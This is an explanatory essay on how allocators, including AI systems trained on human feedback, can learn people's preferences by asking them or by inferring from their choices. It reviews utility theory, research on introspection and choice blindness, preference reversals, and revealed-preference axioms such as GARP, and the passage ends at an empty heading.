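# Eliciting human preferences versus inferring them from choices when AI allocates resources

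## What does an allocator need to know about people's preferences?

An allocator is a person, institution or AI system that divides scarce things, such as school places, donor organs, working hours or money, among people who want them to different degrees. It can learn what people want through preference elicitation, which means asking them to rank or rate options, answer questions or describe their wishes in words. It can also infer their preferences from behaviour, by observing what they choose and working out which preferences would explain those choices.

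An allocator can work without knowing people's preferences. *Visibly Fair Mechanisms* (2025) notes that a rule can assign things by priority, capacity or administrative aims without consulting the people concerned. But such a rule will produce the allocation that suits them best only by luck.

Suppose a manager wants to know which shifts a worker called Ana would like. The manager can ask her, and her answer is a stated preference. The manager can also infer a revealed preference from what she chose and what she could have chosen instead. For example, if Ana has twice swapped an evening shift for a morning one when she could have kept the evening shift, this suggests that she prefers mornings. Or the manager can predict her preferences from other data, such as her commute and what colleagues in similar circumstances asked for, without asking her or waiting for her to choose. If Ana picks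 the better of two imaginary rosters, her answer is still a stated preference, because she does not have to work the roster she picks.

### Order and strength

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective, meaning that they belong to somebody, and comparative, meaning that they set one thing against another. "Mornings are good" is not a preference because it doesn't compare mornings with anything. Ana may like evenings better for the traffic and mornings better for her children, and her preference, all things considered, is the ranking she reaches after weighing both.

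If a person can compare every pair of options, and her comparisons never run in a circle, then we can give each option in any finite list a number, called an ordinal utility, that is higher the more she likes it. Economists can test whether people's choices are consistent in this way. Ordinal utilities show only the order of her preferences, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe the same person equally well.

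Arithmetic on numbers that show only the order of a person's preferences is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. A coin toss between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and a toss between options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first toss looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the options in the same order, but the second toss then averages 5 and looks better.

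Cardinal utilities represent how strongly a person prefers one option to another, as well as the order in which they rank them. Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could accurately measure quantities of pleasure, and that social scientists should make do with order. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to infer strength from people's preferences between gambles, without measuring pleasure.

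The resulting procedure, the standard gamble, starts from a person's best and worst options. Give the best the number 1 and the worst the number 0. Then offer her a choice between some middle option for certain and a gamble that yields the best option with probability *p* and the worst with probability 1 − *p*. With *p* near 1 she will take the gamble, and with *p* near 0 she will take the sure thing. Somewhere between lies a value at which she is indifferent, and that value is the utility of the middle option, because

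*u*(middle) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

In the encyclopedia's example, somebody who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. This puts Bangkok three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The end points are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so if Amsterdam scores 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok scores 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. The method assumes that people value a gamble at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Somebody who hates gambling itself will want a higher chance of Cardiff before accepting the gamble, and may seem to like Bangkok more than she does.

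Wang, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, tried three methods on the same 40 women, who were considering or undergoing breast reconstruction after a mastectomy. Each woman ranked nine cards, one for each possible outcome, and then rated them on a scale from 0 to 100. Finally, she chose between a gamble and a sure, intermediate outcome. An interviewer started the gamble at a 100% chance of her best outcome and lowered the chance step by step until she chose the sure outcome. The ranking took about four minutes and raised no concerns, but it could not show how much more a woman wanted one outcome than the next. The rating showed this and took about three minutes. The gamble took longest, and nine women had questions or concerns about it.

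### Three workers and three shifts

Ana, Ben and Cleo must each take one of three shifts. All of them rank morning over evening and evening over night. Standard gambles give these utilities:

| | Morning | Evening | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Cleo | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Ana would give up a sure evening shift for a gamble between a morning and a night shift only if the chance of a morning were at least 90%. Ben would accept a 20% chance. So Ana finds evenings nearly as good as mornings, while Ben finds them nearly as bad as nights.

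An allocator who has only the rankings sees three identical lists. The obvious procedure is to let people pick in a random order. The first takes the morning, the second the evening and the third the night, so everyone has a one-in-three chance of each shift. Ana can expect (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or 0.63, Ben 0.40 and Cleo 0.50, for an expected total of 1.53.

An allocator that knows how strong each person's preferences are can do better. The morning is worth 1 to anyone and the night is worth 0, so the total depends only on who works the evening. It is 1.2 if Ben does, 1.5 if Cleo does and 1.9 if Ana does. Ana should therefore work the evening, and Ben and Cleo can toss a coin for the morning, with the loser working the night.

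Near-identical rankings are common because people tend to value the same qualities. *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, 2009) looked at grade 9 applications to Boston's public schools in 2007–08. Only 8 of the 26 schools had more first-choice applicants than seats, whereas about 22 would have if families' preferences had been unrelated. The paper also gives an example that resembles the three shifts. Three students compete for single seats at three schools, which they all rank in the same order. Two of them value the schools at 0.8, 0.2 and 0, while the third values them at 0.6, 0.4 and 0. A plain lottery gives each student an expected value of 1/3. If the third student takes the middle school for certain and the other two draw lots for the best and the worst, each student's expected value is 0.4.

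Everybody gains there, so nobody has to decide whose gain counts for more. The shifts come close to this. If Ana works evenings and a coin toss decides between Ben and Cleo, Ana's expected value rises from 0.63 to 0.9 and Ben's from 0.4 to 0.5, while Cleo's stays at 0.5.

With more people, the loss from ignoring strength of preference can be much larger. Computer scientists call the worst-case ratio between the best possible total and a rule's total its distortion. In the shift example the ratio is only about 1.24. According to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), when *n* people each receive one of *n* items, the distortion of picking in random order grows with the square root of *n*, and no rule that uses only rankings can improve on that rate. For a hundred people, that means a factor on the order of ten. Ordinary cases may be far milder, but the possible loss is large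 enough that *A Few Queries Go a Long Way* (2020) investigates how much an allocator would gain by adding a few questions about strength to each person's ranking. Both works compare totals, though, and the square-root result assumes that someone has already put everyone's values on the same scale.

### Adding up different people's utilities

The standard gamble cannot supply that common scale. Each person's numbers run from her own worst option to her own best, and an allocator cannot tell from her answers how far apart the two are. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory points out that two people could rank everything alike and answer every gamble alike, even if the options range from a living hell to a dream come true for one of them and from bad to quite bad for the other.

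Suppose Ana is easygoing, and the gap between the best and worst shifts matters a tenth as much to her as it does to Ben and Cleo. On a common scale, her utilities would be 0.1, 0.09 and 0. She would answer every gamble as before, but the highest total is now 1.5, with Ben on mornings, Cleo on evenings and Ana on nights.

Wang and colleagues' results show how much ratings depend on the end points of the scale. At first the women spread their nine outcomes over the whole scale from 0 to 100. Then the interviewer added a card marked "death", which changed the bottom of the scale but not the nine outcomes, and 17 of 39 women moved all nine to 100 or close to it.

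The economist Kenneth Arrow held that comparisons of welfare make sense only within one person's own ranking. His impossibility theorem shows that, on this view, no rule for merging individual rankings into a social ranking satisfies a short list of apparently mild conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that Amartya Sen proved the impossibility still holds when utilities are cardinal, meaning that they measure strength of preference, if they cannot be compared between people. To add utilities, an allocator needs a common unit but not a common zero, because raising all of one person's utilities by 5 raises every possible total by 5 and doesn't change which allocation is best.

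A common solution, used in the table, is to score everybody's best option 1 and everybody's worst 0. This gives each person's full range equal weight. But it also treats somebody who is happy with cheap food and somebody whom only caviar satisfies as equally well off when each gets their favourite, and it is far from obvious that this is fair. Comparing people by their resources instead is morally less awkward, but then the measure no longer depends on their preferences. The figure of 1.9 therefore rests on a value judgement as well as on data. An allocator has to make such a judgement to add people's scores together, whether it does so openly or leaves the judgement hidden in the scaling.

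### When the allocator is an AI system

Value learning means getting an AI system to learn what people want and act on it. The standard method for large language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and the developer pools the comparisons and uses them to train the model, often through a second model that has learned to score answers as people would. People only have to recognise the better of two answers, so nobody has to write down what makes an answer good.

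A system whose decisions affect several people who disagree faces the manager's problem with the shifts. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) argues that pooling feedback largely avoids the question of how to combine conflicting preferences, and cites work showing that pooling can give minorities too little weight. In its framework, the developer represents each person's utility separately and then maximises a weighted sum, *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + …, with one weight per person. The weights serve as the common scale, and somebody has to choose them. An AI allocator can put more questions to more people than any manager could, but, like the manager with three identical rankings, it cannot learn from more data of the same kind how much Ana's evening counts against Ben's.

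In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare pairs of results that an allocation system might produce, such as different balances of deaths on the waiting list, survival after surgery and equity. About 40 questions per person were enough to estimate the weight each participant gave to each aim. The researchers combined the weights and used a program to search for the policy that best satisfied them. Measured by the participants' combined utilities, current US policy achieves 66% of what perfect hindsight would allow, and the new policy achieves 95%. The participants said how a system should treat everybody. An allocator may need to know both that and how much each patient wants a transplant.

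### Telling and showing

People could tell an AI system their preferences, by answering questions or describing them in plain words, or a person or a program could infer those preferences from their choices. Those who favour using choices doubt that people know their own preferences well enough to state them, can find the words, or will always be candid when something is at stake. Some economists go further and would leave allocation to markets, where people act on their preferences and bear the cost. Those who favour asking reply that behaviour is an unreliable guide to preferences. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* imagines a smart pantry that sees its owner eat Doritos whenever they are available and infers that she prefers them, when she might prefer something healthier and be giving in to habit. Similarly, a doctor's late-afternoon prescriptions may reflect tiredness rather than the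 doctor's preferences.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) report an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI system better through choices than through prompts they wrote themselves. As few as two choices predicted as well as a prompt did. The researchers attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of turning a preference into a prompt. When asked which method would work better, subjects often picked the less accurate one.

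This is evidence against free description, but it is little evidence against other ways of asking. The heart study supports the same conclusion. Zilberstein and colleagues also let participants explain their answers in their own words and gave the explanations to language models. None of the models predicted people's answers more accurately than the simple weighted sum. But that sum came from comparisons between hypothetical outcomes, so it also relied on what people said.

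## Do people know their own preferences?

Asking people what they want and watching what they choose both assume that there is a preference to find. The statement "I know what I want" may mean any of four things. Ana, the worker whose manager is assigning shifts, may *have* a preference, meaning that she ranks mornings above evenings. She may be *aware* of it, so that the ranking comes to mind when she thinks about the two. She may be able to *articulate* it, for instance by explaining that she wants mornings only during school terms. And she may *report* it to her manager, or keep quiet to look flexible.

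People may have no preference, or may have one that they don't notice, can't describe or won't disclose. Each problem calls for a different remedy. Someone who has never worked shifts may have no preference yet, so a questionnaire can't reveal one. If a worker swaps out of every evening shift without noticing the habit, her shift record is a better guide than an interview. If she recognises a good roster on sight but can't describe it, the manager should show her some rosters. If she is holding back, better questions won't help unless she also has a reason to answer candidly.

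### Mental states or patterns of choice?

Whether Ana could be wrong about her own preference depends partly on what a preference is. The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes it to be an all-things-considered judgement. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the broader view that preferences are real mental states. They argue by analogy with physics, where scientists accept that electrons exist, although nobody observes one directly, because their best theories need them. The best theories of economic decisions similarly need something that motivates people, alongside beliefs about what their actions will bring. So economists should accept that preferences exist too, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories.

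Dietrich and List discuss an example from Amartya Sen in which a host offers a guest a large, a medium and a small apple, and the guest takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are offered, the guest takes the small one. No single ranking of the apples explains both choices, because the guest takes medium over small the first time and small over medium the second. The guest may think it rude to take the biggest apple on offer, want the host's approval, or care about the whole situation in some more complicated way. All these explanations fit the choices, but they predict different answers to the question "why did you take that one?" and may predict different choices when nobody is looking.

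In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that economists should test their theories only against choices, and that two theories which predict the same choices are equivalent. On this view, "Ana prefers mornings" summarizes what Ana picks or would pick.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, makes the best case for treating preferences as patterns of choice rather than mental states, though she has no objection to talk of mental states in general. She points out that people choose from habit, on impulse, out of obligation or after long deliberation, and that economists have applied the same models to rats and pigeons. If preferences are patterns of choice, one theory covers all of these cases, whatever goes on inside the chooser. Thoma adds that the preferences in economic models are too specific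 to be plausible mental states. People recognisably feel a desire for coffee, but someone who likes coffee doesn't always choose it. A model that makes her choices consistent therefore has to rank much narrower options, such as coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late, with enough left for her flatmate. Few people have such rankings in mind. Thoma concludes that the desire for coffee is a mental state, while the detailed ranking is a description of behaviour from which an observer can infer the desire.

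This view has trouble with mistakes. If Ana takes a night shift because she wrongly believes that the evening shifts are taken, her choice doesn't show that she prefers nights to evenings. Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) accepts that an observer must consider the chooser's state of mind when describing the options, but maintains that the preference itself is still behavioural. That seems fair, but it weakens the case for ignoring what people say, because the easiest way to find out what Ana believed is to ask her. Guala rejects both camps and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and may be produced by different mechanisms in different agents.

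Even if preferences are mental states, it doesn't follow that their owner knows them best. Dietrich and List treat people's reports as one more kind of evidence about something hidden, which leaves open how good the evidence is. If preferences are instead patterns of choice, Ana's statement that she prefers mornings is a forecast of her own behaviour, and a manager with good records might forecast it better. On either view, experiments have to settle how well she knows her own preferences.

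### Explaining one's own choices

The most influential evidence against self-knowledge comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best quality. They picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

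In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then played a word-association game. Learning pairs such as "ocean–moon" doubled the share of related answers, such as "Tide" for a detergent, from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason for their answers, although nearly all could remember the pairs. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

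People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. For some students, the researchers cut a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut did not detectably change how moving students found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Those who had not read it predicted nearly the same thing. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices much as an outsider would, by judging which causes seem plausible, and that they are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

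Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The favoured position has also varied between studies. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several later experiments in which people favoured the middle of a row.

More importantly, the studies concern people's awareness of the *causes* of their choices. A person can be wrong about why she likes evenings least and still be right that she likes them least. The shoppers were choosing between identical stockings, so they had no real preference to report, and their picks are poor evidence of one. Someone who inferred their preferences from those picks would also be wrong to conclude that they preferred the stockings on the right.

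Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people know how much weight they give to each attribute of an option, a kind of self-knowledge that matters more to an allocator. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each with nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Then they reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers fitted statistical models to each person's choices to estimate the weights actually used, and compared these with the reported weights. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reported weights rose and fell exactly in line with the fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 for real films, where participants later had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The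 researchers also described the housing task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

Part of this success came from easy cases, since about half the participants in the housing studies used only one attribute and only had to name it. Without these participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

Morris and colleagues tested whether people were just working out their weights from their own behaviour by showing each person's choices to somebody else and paying that observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The people who had made the choices did better without a bonus, which suggests that they knew something their choices did not show. This is the best evidence for special access and against the idea that people know themselves only as an outside observer would.

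People were less accurate in describing how they chose, such as whether they had weighed every attribute or looked at only one. Between 35% and 47% got it completely right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how introspective people thought they were did not predict it. An allocator therefore can't identify whose answers to trust by asking people how self-aware they are.

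The two sets of findings are compatible. People may know quite well which reasons they weigh, such as the size of a home they might rent, and miss influences they would never have considered reasons, such as the position of a pair of stockings they might buy. The housing task also made it easy for participants to report their reasons. The experimenters told them in advance to notice how they were choosing and listed the attributes, so nobody had to find words for what mattered. The results therefore support asking people to rate a list of considerations more than asking them for a free description, a task on which Ellis and Huang's subjects did badly.

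### Defending a choice that one didn't make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, or about a quarter if we include those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

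The effect has also appeared with consumer goods. Studies using faces are more open to this objection because the two faces may be about equally attractive and nothing depends on the choice. In 2010, Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a tasting stall in a supermarket and secretly switched the jams and teas that shoppers had picked. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers missed at least half of the switches.

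Choice blindness is mainly a reason to distrust people's explanations of their preferences. People gave fluent, specific explanations for options they had turned down, so such an explanation is poor evidence that a preference lies behind it. Choice blindness also shows that people are only weakly aware of what they chose a moment earlier. It is harder to say whether it shows that they had no preference, since a shopper might slightly prefer cinnamon-apple but not care enough to check.

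In a 2014 follow-up study, Johansson, Hall and colleagues let people choose again between the same faces after a swap, and found that they had become more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. Believing they had chosen that face seems to have changed their preference. If an allocator misrecords someone's choice and asks her to confirm it, she may therefore sincerely agree.

### When choosing and pricing disagree

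Preference reversals raise doubts about whether people *have* a single ranking at all. The usual experiment offers two bets with nearly the same average value. David Grether and Charles Plott used this pair, among others:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Otherwise | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35/36 | $4 | lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 | $16 | lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people choose a safe bet over a long shot, but ask for more money to sell the long shot. Suppose somebody chooses the safe bet, but the lowest price she would accept is $3.50 for the safe bet and $5 for the long shot. If those prices are what the bets are worth to her, she should prefer the long shot. Her preferences are then circular, so no utility numbers can represent them.

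Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Two years later, Lichtenstein and Slovic found reversals among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

The economists Grether and Plott set out to explain away the finding that people often choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed thirteen possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and the earlier experimenters being psychologists, and designed experiments to test them. Some participants' answers determined how much real money they received, under a selling procedure that gives people no reason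 to misstate a price if they value gambles as standard theory assumes. These participants still put a higher price on the long shot in 70% of the cases where they chose the safe bet, compared with 56% among participants with nothing at stake. The opposite reversal was much rarer, at 13% and 11% respectively, so random carelessness can't account for the pattern.

Many people whose choices and prices disagree may still have a preference between the bets, but misstate it when asked for a dollar value. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated circular preferences from distorted prices and found that circular preferences explained only about a tenth of reversals. Most came from people asking too much for the long shot, apparently because a question about money draws attention to the size of the prize.

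Both halves of the reversal were actions with real consequences, since Grether and Plott's participants could end up selling the bet at the price they named or better. An economist would infer one ranking from the sales alone and the other from the choices alone, so the result doesn't show that choices are a better guide to preferences than questions. The choice-pattern view can restore consistency by counting "the long shot, when choosing" and "the long shot, when selling" as different options, just as Thoma's coffee drinker has different options on different mornings. But then people's choices no longer predict what payment they will accept, and prediction was the view's main attraction.

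### Arbitrary prices

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec raised a similar doubt about strength of preference in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing they might have to buy it. Those whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

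Whatever their numbers, nearly all the students still offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. They seem to have known which items they preferred without having a firm sense of how much money each was worth. Similarly, Ana's ranking in the shift example could be stable even if the 0.9 she gives to evenings depends on the last number she heard. That would be a problem for an allocator that uses strength of preference to break ties between identical rankings.

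Studies disagree about how large the effect is. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) ran similar experiments and found very weak effects or none. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another experiment from the 2003 paper, in which people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect than the original. A later meta-analysis found a moderate average effect. Anchors probably change the prices people name for unfamiliar goods, but a threefold difference is not typical.

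### Discovered or constructed?

Plott came to think that results like these reflect inexperience. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed that people have consistent preferences and discover them through practice, feedback and incentives. In his view, a person's first answers to an unfamiliar question are confused, but they become more consistent as she learns what she likes. Many psychologists think instead that people construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The economist James Buchanan held that preferences arise only in the process of exchange.

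Some evidence supports Plott. In a 1996 study, James Cox and Grether had people price bets in repeated auctions, and the usual reversals had largely disappeared by the fifth round. In field experiments, Jonathan Alevy, Craig Landry and List found that some inexperienced consumers were susceptible to anchoring, but found no evidence that experienced traders were.

However, people's choices can settle down without their having discovered what they prefer. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) found that people in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. Such a group will become more consistent even if its members are only copying the market. To tell discovery from imitation, an experimenter would need to show that people who start from different prices end up making the same bids, and that those bids reflect their own tastes.

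Even if Plott is right, his view is most useful where people choose often. Ana can try a month of evenings and find out whether she likes them. A patient considering breast reconstruction, or a family applying to a secondary school, usually gets one attempt, so the allocator has to act on an answer from someone with little experience of the choice. It should give people whatever practice is possible, such as trial periods, worked examples and a chance to revise, and ask the same question in two formats when a lot depends on the answer. If the two answers disagree, its numbers are less reliable than they look.

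### What a list of preferences leaves out

Even if Ana's answers are stable, and she knows them and reports them faithfully, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system that learned only her preferences would still miss something important. They describe preferences as the output of a process in which people evaluate their options in light of particular values, such as health, honesty or beauty, and weigh those values against each other, where they can, before deciding. "A is better than B" records only the result of that process, without the reasons for it.

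The reasons behind a preference matter most when a new option appears. If Ana prefers morning shifts because she wants to be home when her children return from school, she'll probably dislike a new split shift that brings her back at four o'clock. If she prefers them because of the traffic, she may not mind it. Her ranking of "morning, evening, night" is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to predict how she would feel about the split shift.

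Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that the weighing sometimes fails. In one of their examples, a person must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better and not regard them as equal either, in which case she has no preference for introspection to uncover. A system that requires a number for each option will record a ranking she does not have.

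In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences mix values with everything else that affects behaviour. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Economists have tried to separate out these other influences, for instance by excluding choices made under addiction or with poor information. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding what counts as addiction or poor information requires a view of what is good for people, which the preferences can't supply. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent what people care about and why, and separate lasting values from passing tastes.

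The obvious objection is that people seemed worst at reporting their reasons. Johansson and Hall's participants explained why they had chosen faces that they had in fact rejected. An AI system that asks people why they want things may collect plausible stories and generalise from them with great confidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, arguing that reasons can justify people's actions even if they do not cause them, and that a system could aim to act on what people can justify. That goal is coherent, but it differs from giving people what they want, and the two will conflict whenever someone wants something she cannot justify.

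Morris and colleagues' results weaken the objection somewhat, since people reported the weights behind their choices well when they were given a list of sensible considerations. But the heart transplant study gives the objection some support, because people's written explanations did not improve on the weighted sum. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Using these models would also require somebody to decide which of Ana's wants count as values and which as tastes, and she might not agree with the result.

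## What do choices reveal about preferences?

People often give unreliable explanations of their choices, so an allocator might decide to study only the choices. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers along these lines in his 1938 paper *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. He pointed out that economists no longer claimed to know utility by introspection, but still made assumptions about people's tastes that introspection couldn't support either. He started instead from what people bought and the prices they faced. His goal, according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left her better off.

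Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that Samuelson advocated ordinal utility from about mid-1938, and that his reputation for wanting to eliminate utility from economics is misleading.

### From purchases to rankings

Suppose a shopper buys only bread and milk. The bundle (1,2) is one loaf and two bottles, and prices are listed in the same order. A bundle *x* costs *p*·*x* at prices *p*, which is the price of each good times its quantity, added together. If she buys *x* when another bundle *y* costs no more, so that *p*·*x* ≥ *p*·*y*, economists say that she reveals a preference for *x* over *y*, and write *x* R *y*. If *y* costs strictly less, they write *x* P *y* and conclude that she strictly prefers *x*, because she could have bought *y* plus a little more of something, and the theory assumes that people always want more.

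Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference rules out direct reversals. If the shopper buys *x* when she could afford *y*, she must not buy *y* on another occasion when she could afford *x*. In symbols, if she buys *x* at prices *p* and a different bundle *y* at prices *q*, then

if *p*·*x* ≥ *p*·*y*, then *q*·*x* > *q*·*y*.

Suppose that a loaf costs $1 and a bottle $2 on Monday, and that the prices are the other way round on Tuesday:

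| | Cost of (1,2) | Cost of (2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1,2) | $5 | $4 |
| Tuesday, prices (2,1) | $4 | $5 |

If a shopper buys bundle (1,2) on Monday and bundle (2,1) on Tuesday, no single ranking may fit both purchases. Suppose that on Monday she paid $5 for (1,2) when (2,1) cost $4, so she must like (1,2) better. On Tuesday she paid $5 for (2,1) when (1,2) cost $4, so she must like (2,1) better.

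If she instead buys (2,1) on Monday and (1,2) on Tuesday, she spends $4 each day, and the other bundle would have cost $5. If she had only $4 to spend each day, she couldn't afford the other bundle, so she never chose one over the other. Her purchases are consistent, but they don't reveal which bundle she prefers, or whether Tuesday's prices left her better off than Monday's.

### Afriat's theorem

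The weak axiom compares only two bundles at a time. A shopper might buy A when she could afford B, B when she could afford C, and C when she could afford A. No pair of purchases conflicts, but she can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, describe how Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom to such cycles in 1950, and how Sydney Afriat in 1967 gave a slightly looser version that works with a finite list of purchases. Hal Varian later named Afriat's condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. In symbols,

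if *x*₁ R *x*₂ R … R *x*ₖ, then not *x*ₖ P *x*₁.

If a chain of purchases ranks bundle A at least as high as bundle B, then under the axiom the shopper must never buy B when A is cheaper. She can buy B when the two cost the same, because she may be indifferent between them.

Anyone who always buys the bundle she likes best, and always wants more, will satisfy GARP. Otherwise her utility would have to fall or stay level at every step of the chain and still end higher than it began. Afriat proved the much less obvious converse, that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function explains all of them. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah put it in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), GARP is the *only* consequence of maximising utility in this setting.

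The theorem also provides a way to check the data. Give each purchase *t* a number *u*ₜ, for how much the shopper likes the bundle, and a positive number λₜ, for how much an extra dollar was worth to her at the time. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there are numbers for which every pair of purchases *s* and *t* meets the condition

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ).

A buyer can like a bundle she didn't buy on day *t* better than the one she did, but by no more than the value to her of the extra money it would have cost. If it would have cost less, she must like it less. A computer can quickly find numbers that meet these conditions or show that there are none.

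In the contradictory case, the other bundle was $1 cheaper each day, so the condition requires *u*(Tuesday) ≤ *u*(Monday) − λ(Monday) and *u*(Monday) ≤ *u*(Tuesday) − λ(Tuesday). Each bundle would have to be worse than the other, which is impossible. In the swapped case, the other bundle was $1 more expensive each day, so the minus signs become plus signs. If both λs are 1, the two utilities can be equal, or either can exceed the other by up to 1. This illustrates a general result in *Revealed Price Preference* (2018): if consistent data don't reveal a preference for bundle A over bundle B, some ranking that fits the data puts B above A.

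The theorem needs the assumption that people want more, because otherwise any purchases would fit a shopper who is indifferent to everything. More data may not settle the matter either. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) notes that GARP remains sufficient even with infinitely many observations, but a shopper's purchases are informative only if her budgets overlap in the right way. If her income rises so fast that she can always afford everything she bought before, and never could have afforded what she buys now, she will satisfy GARP whatever she buys.

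### What consistent choices leave open

Even when choices reveal the order of a person's preferences, they may not show how strong those preferences are. The numbers in Afriat's condition don't measure strength, because many different sets of numbers fit the same purchases. In the shift example, Ana and Ben would make the same choices between shifts, although Ana hardly minds evenings and Ben hates them.

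Choices also reveal preferences only among the options people had. If no manager has offered Ana a four-day week, her shift record can't show that she would take one. Some outcomes aren't available to any individual acting alone. Megger (2024), in *Demonstrated preference in the Austrian economic analysis*, describes a community whose members would all pay a little more for cleaner heating if the others did too. Each expects her neighbours to keep burning rubbish, so she burns it too, and their choices look like those of people who don't care about clean air.

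Indifference is also hard to detect, because an observer sees the same purchase whether or not the buyer had a preference. Caplan (1999), in *The Austrian Search for Realistic Foundations*, points out that someone who picks a green sweater over a blue one may like it better or may be indifferent between the two.

Finally, choices depend on beliefs. If the shopper buys buttermilk because she mistook it for ordinary milk, her purchase looks the same as if she liked buttermilk. Observing more purchases won't reveal the mistake if she keeps making it. Programs that infer people's goals from behaviour have the same problem.

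### Sen's objection

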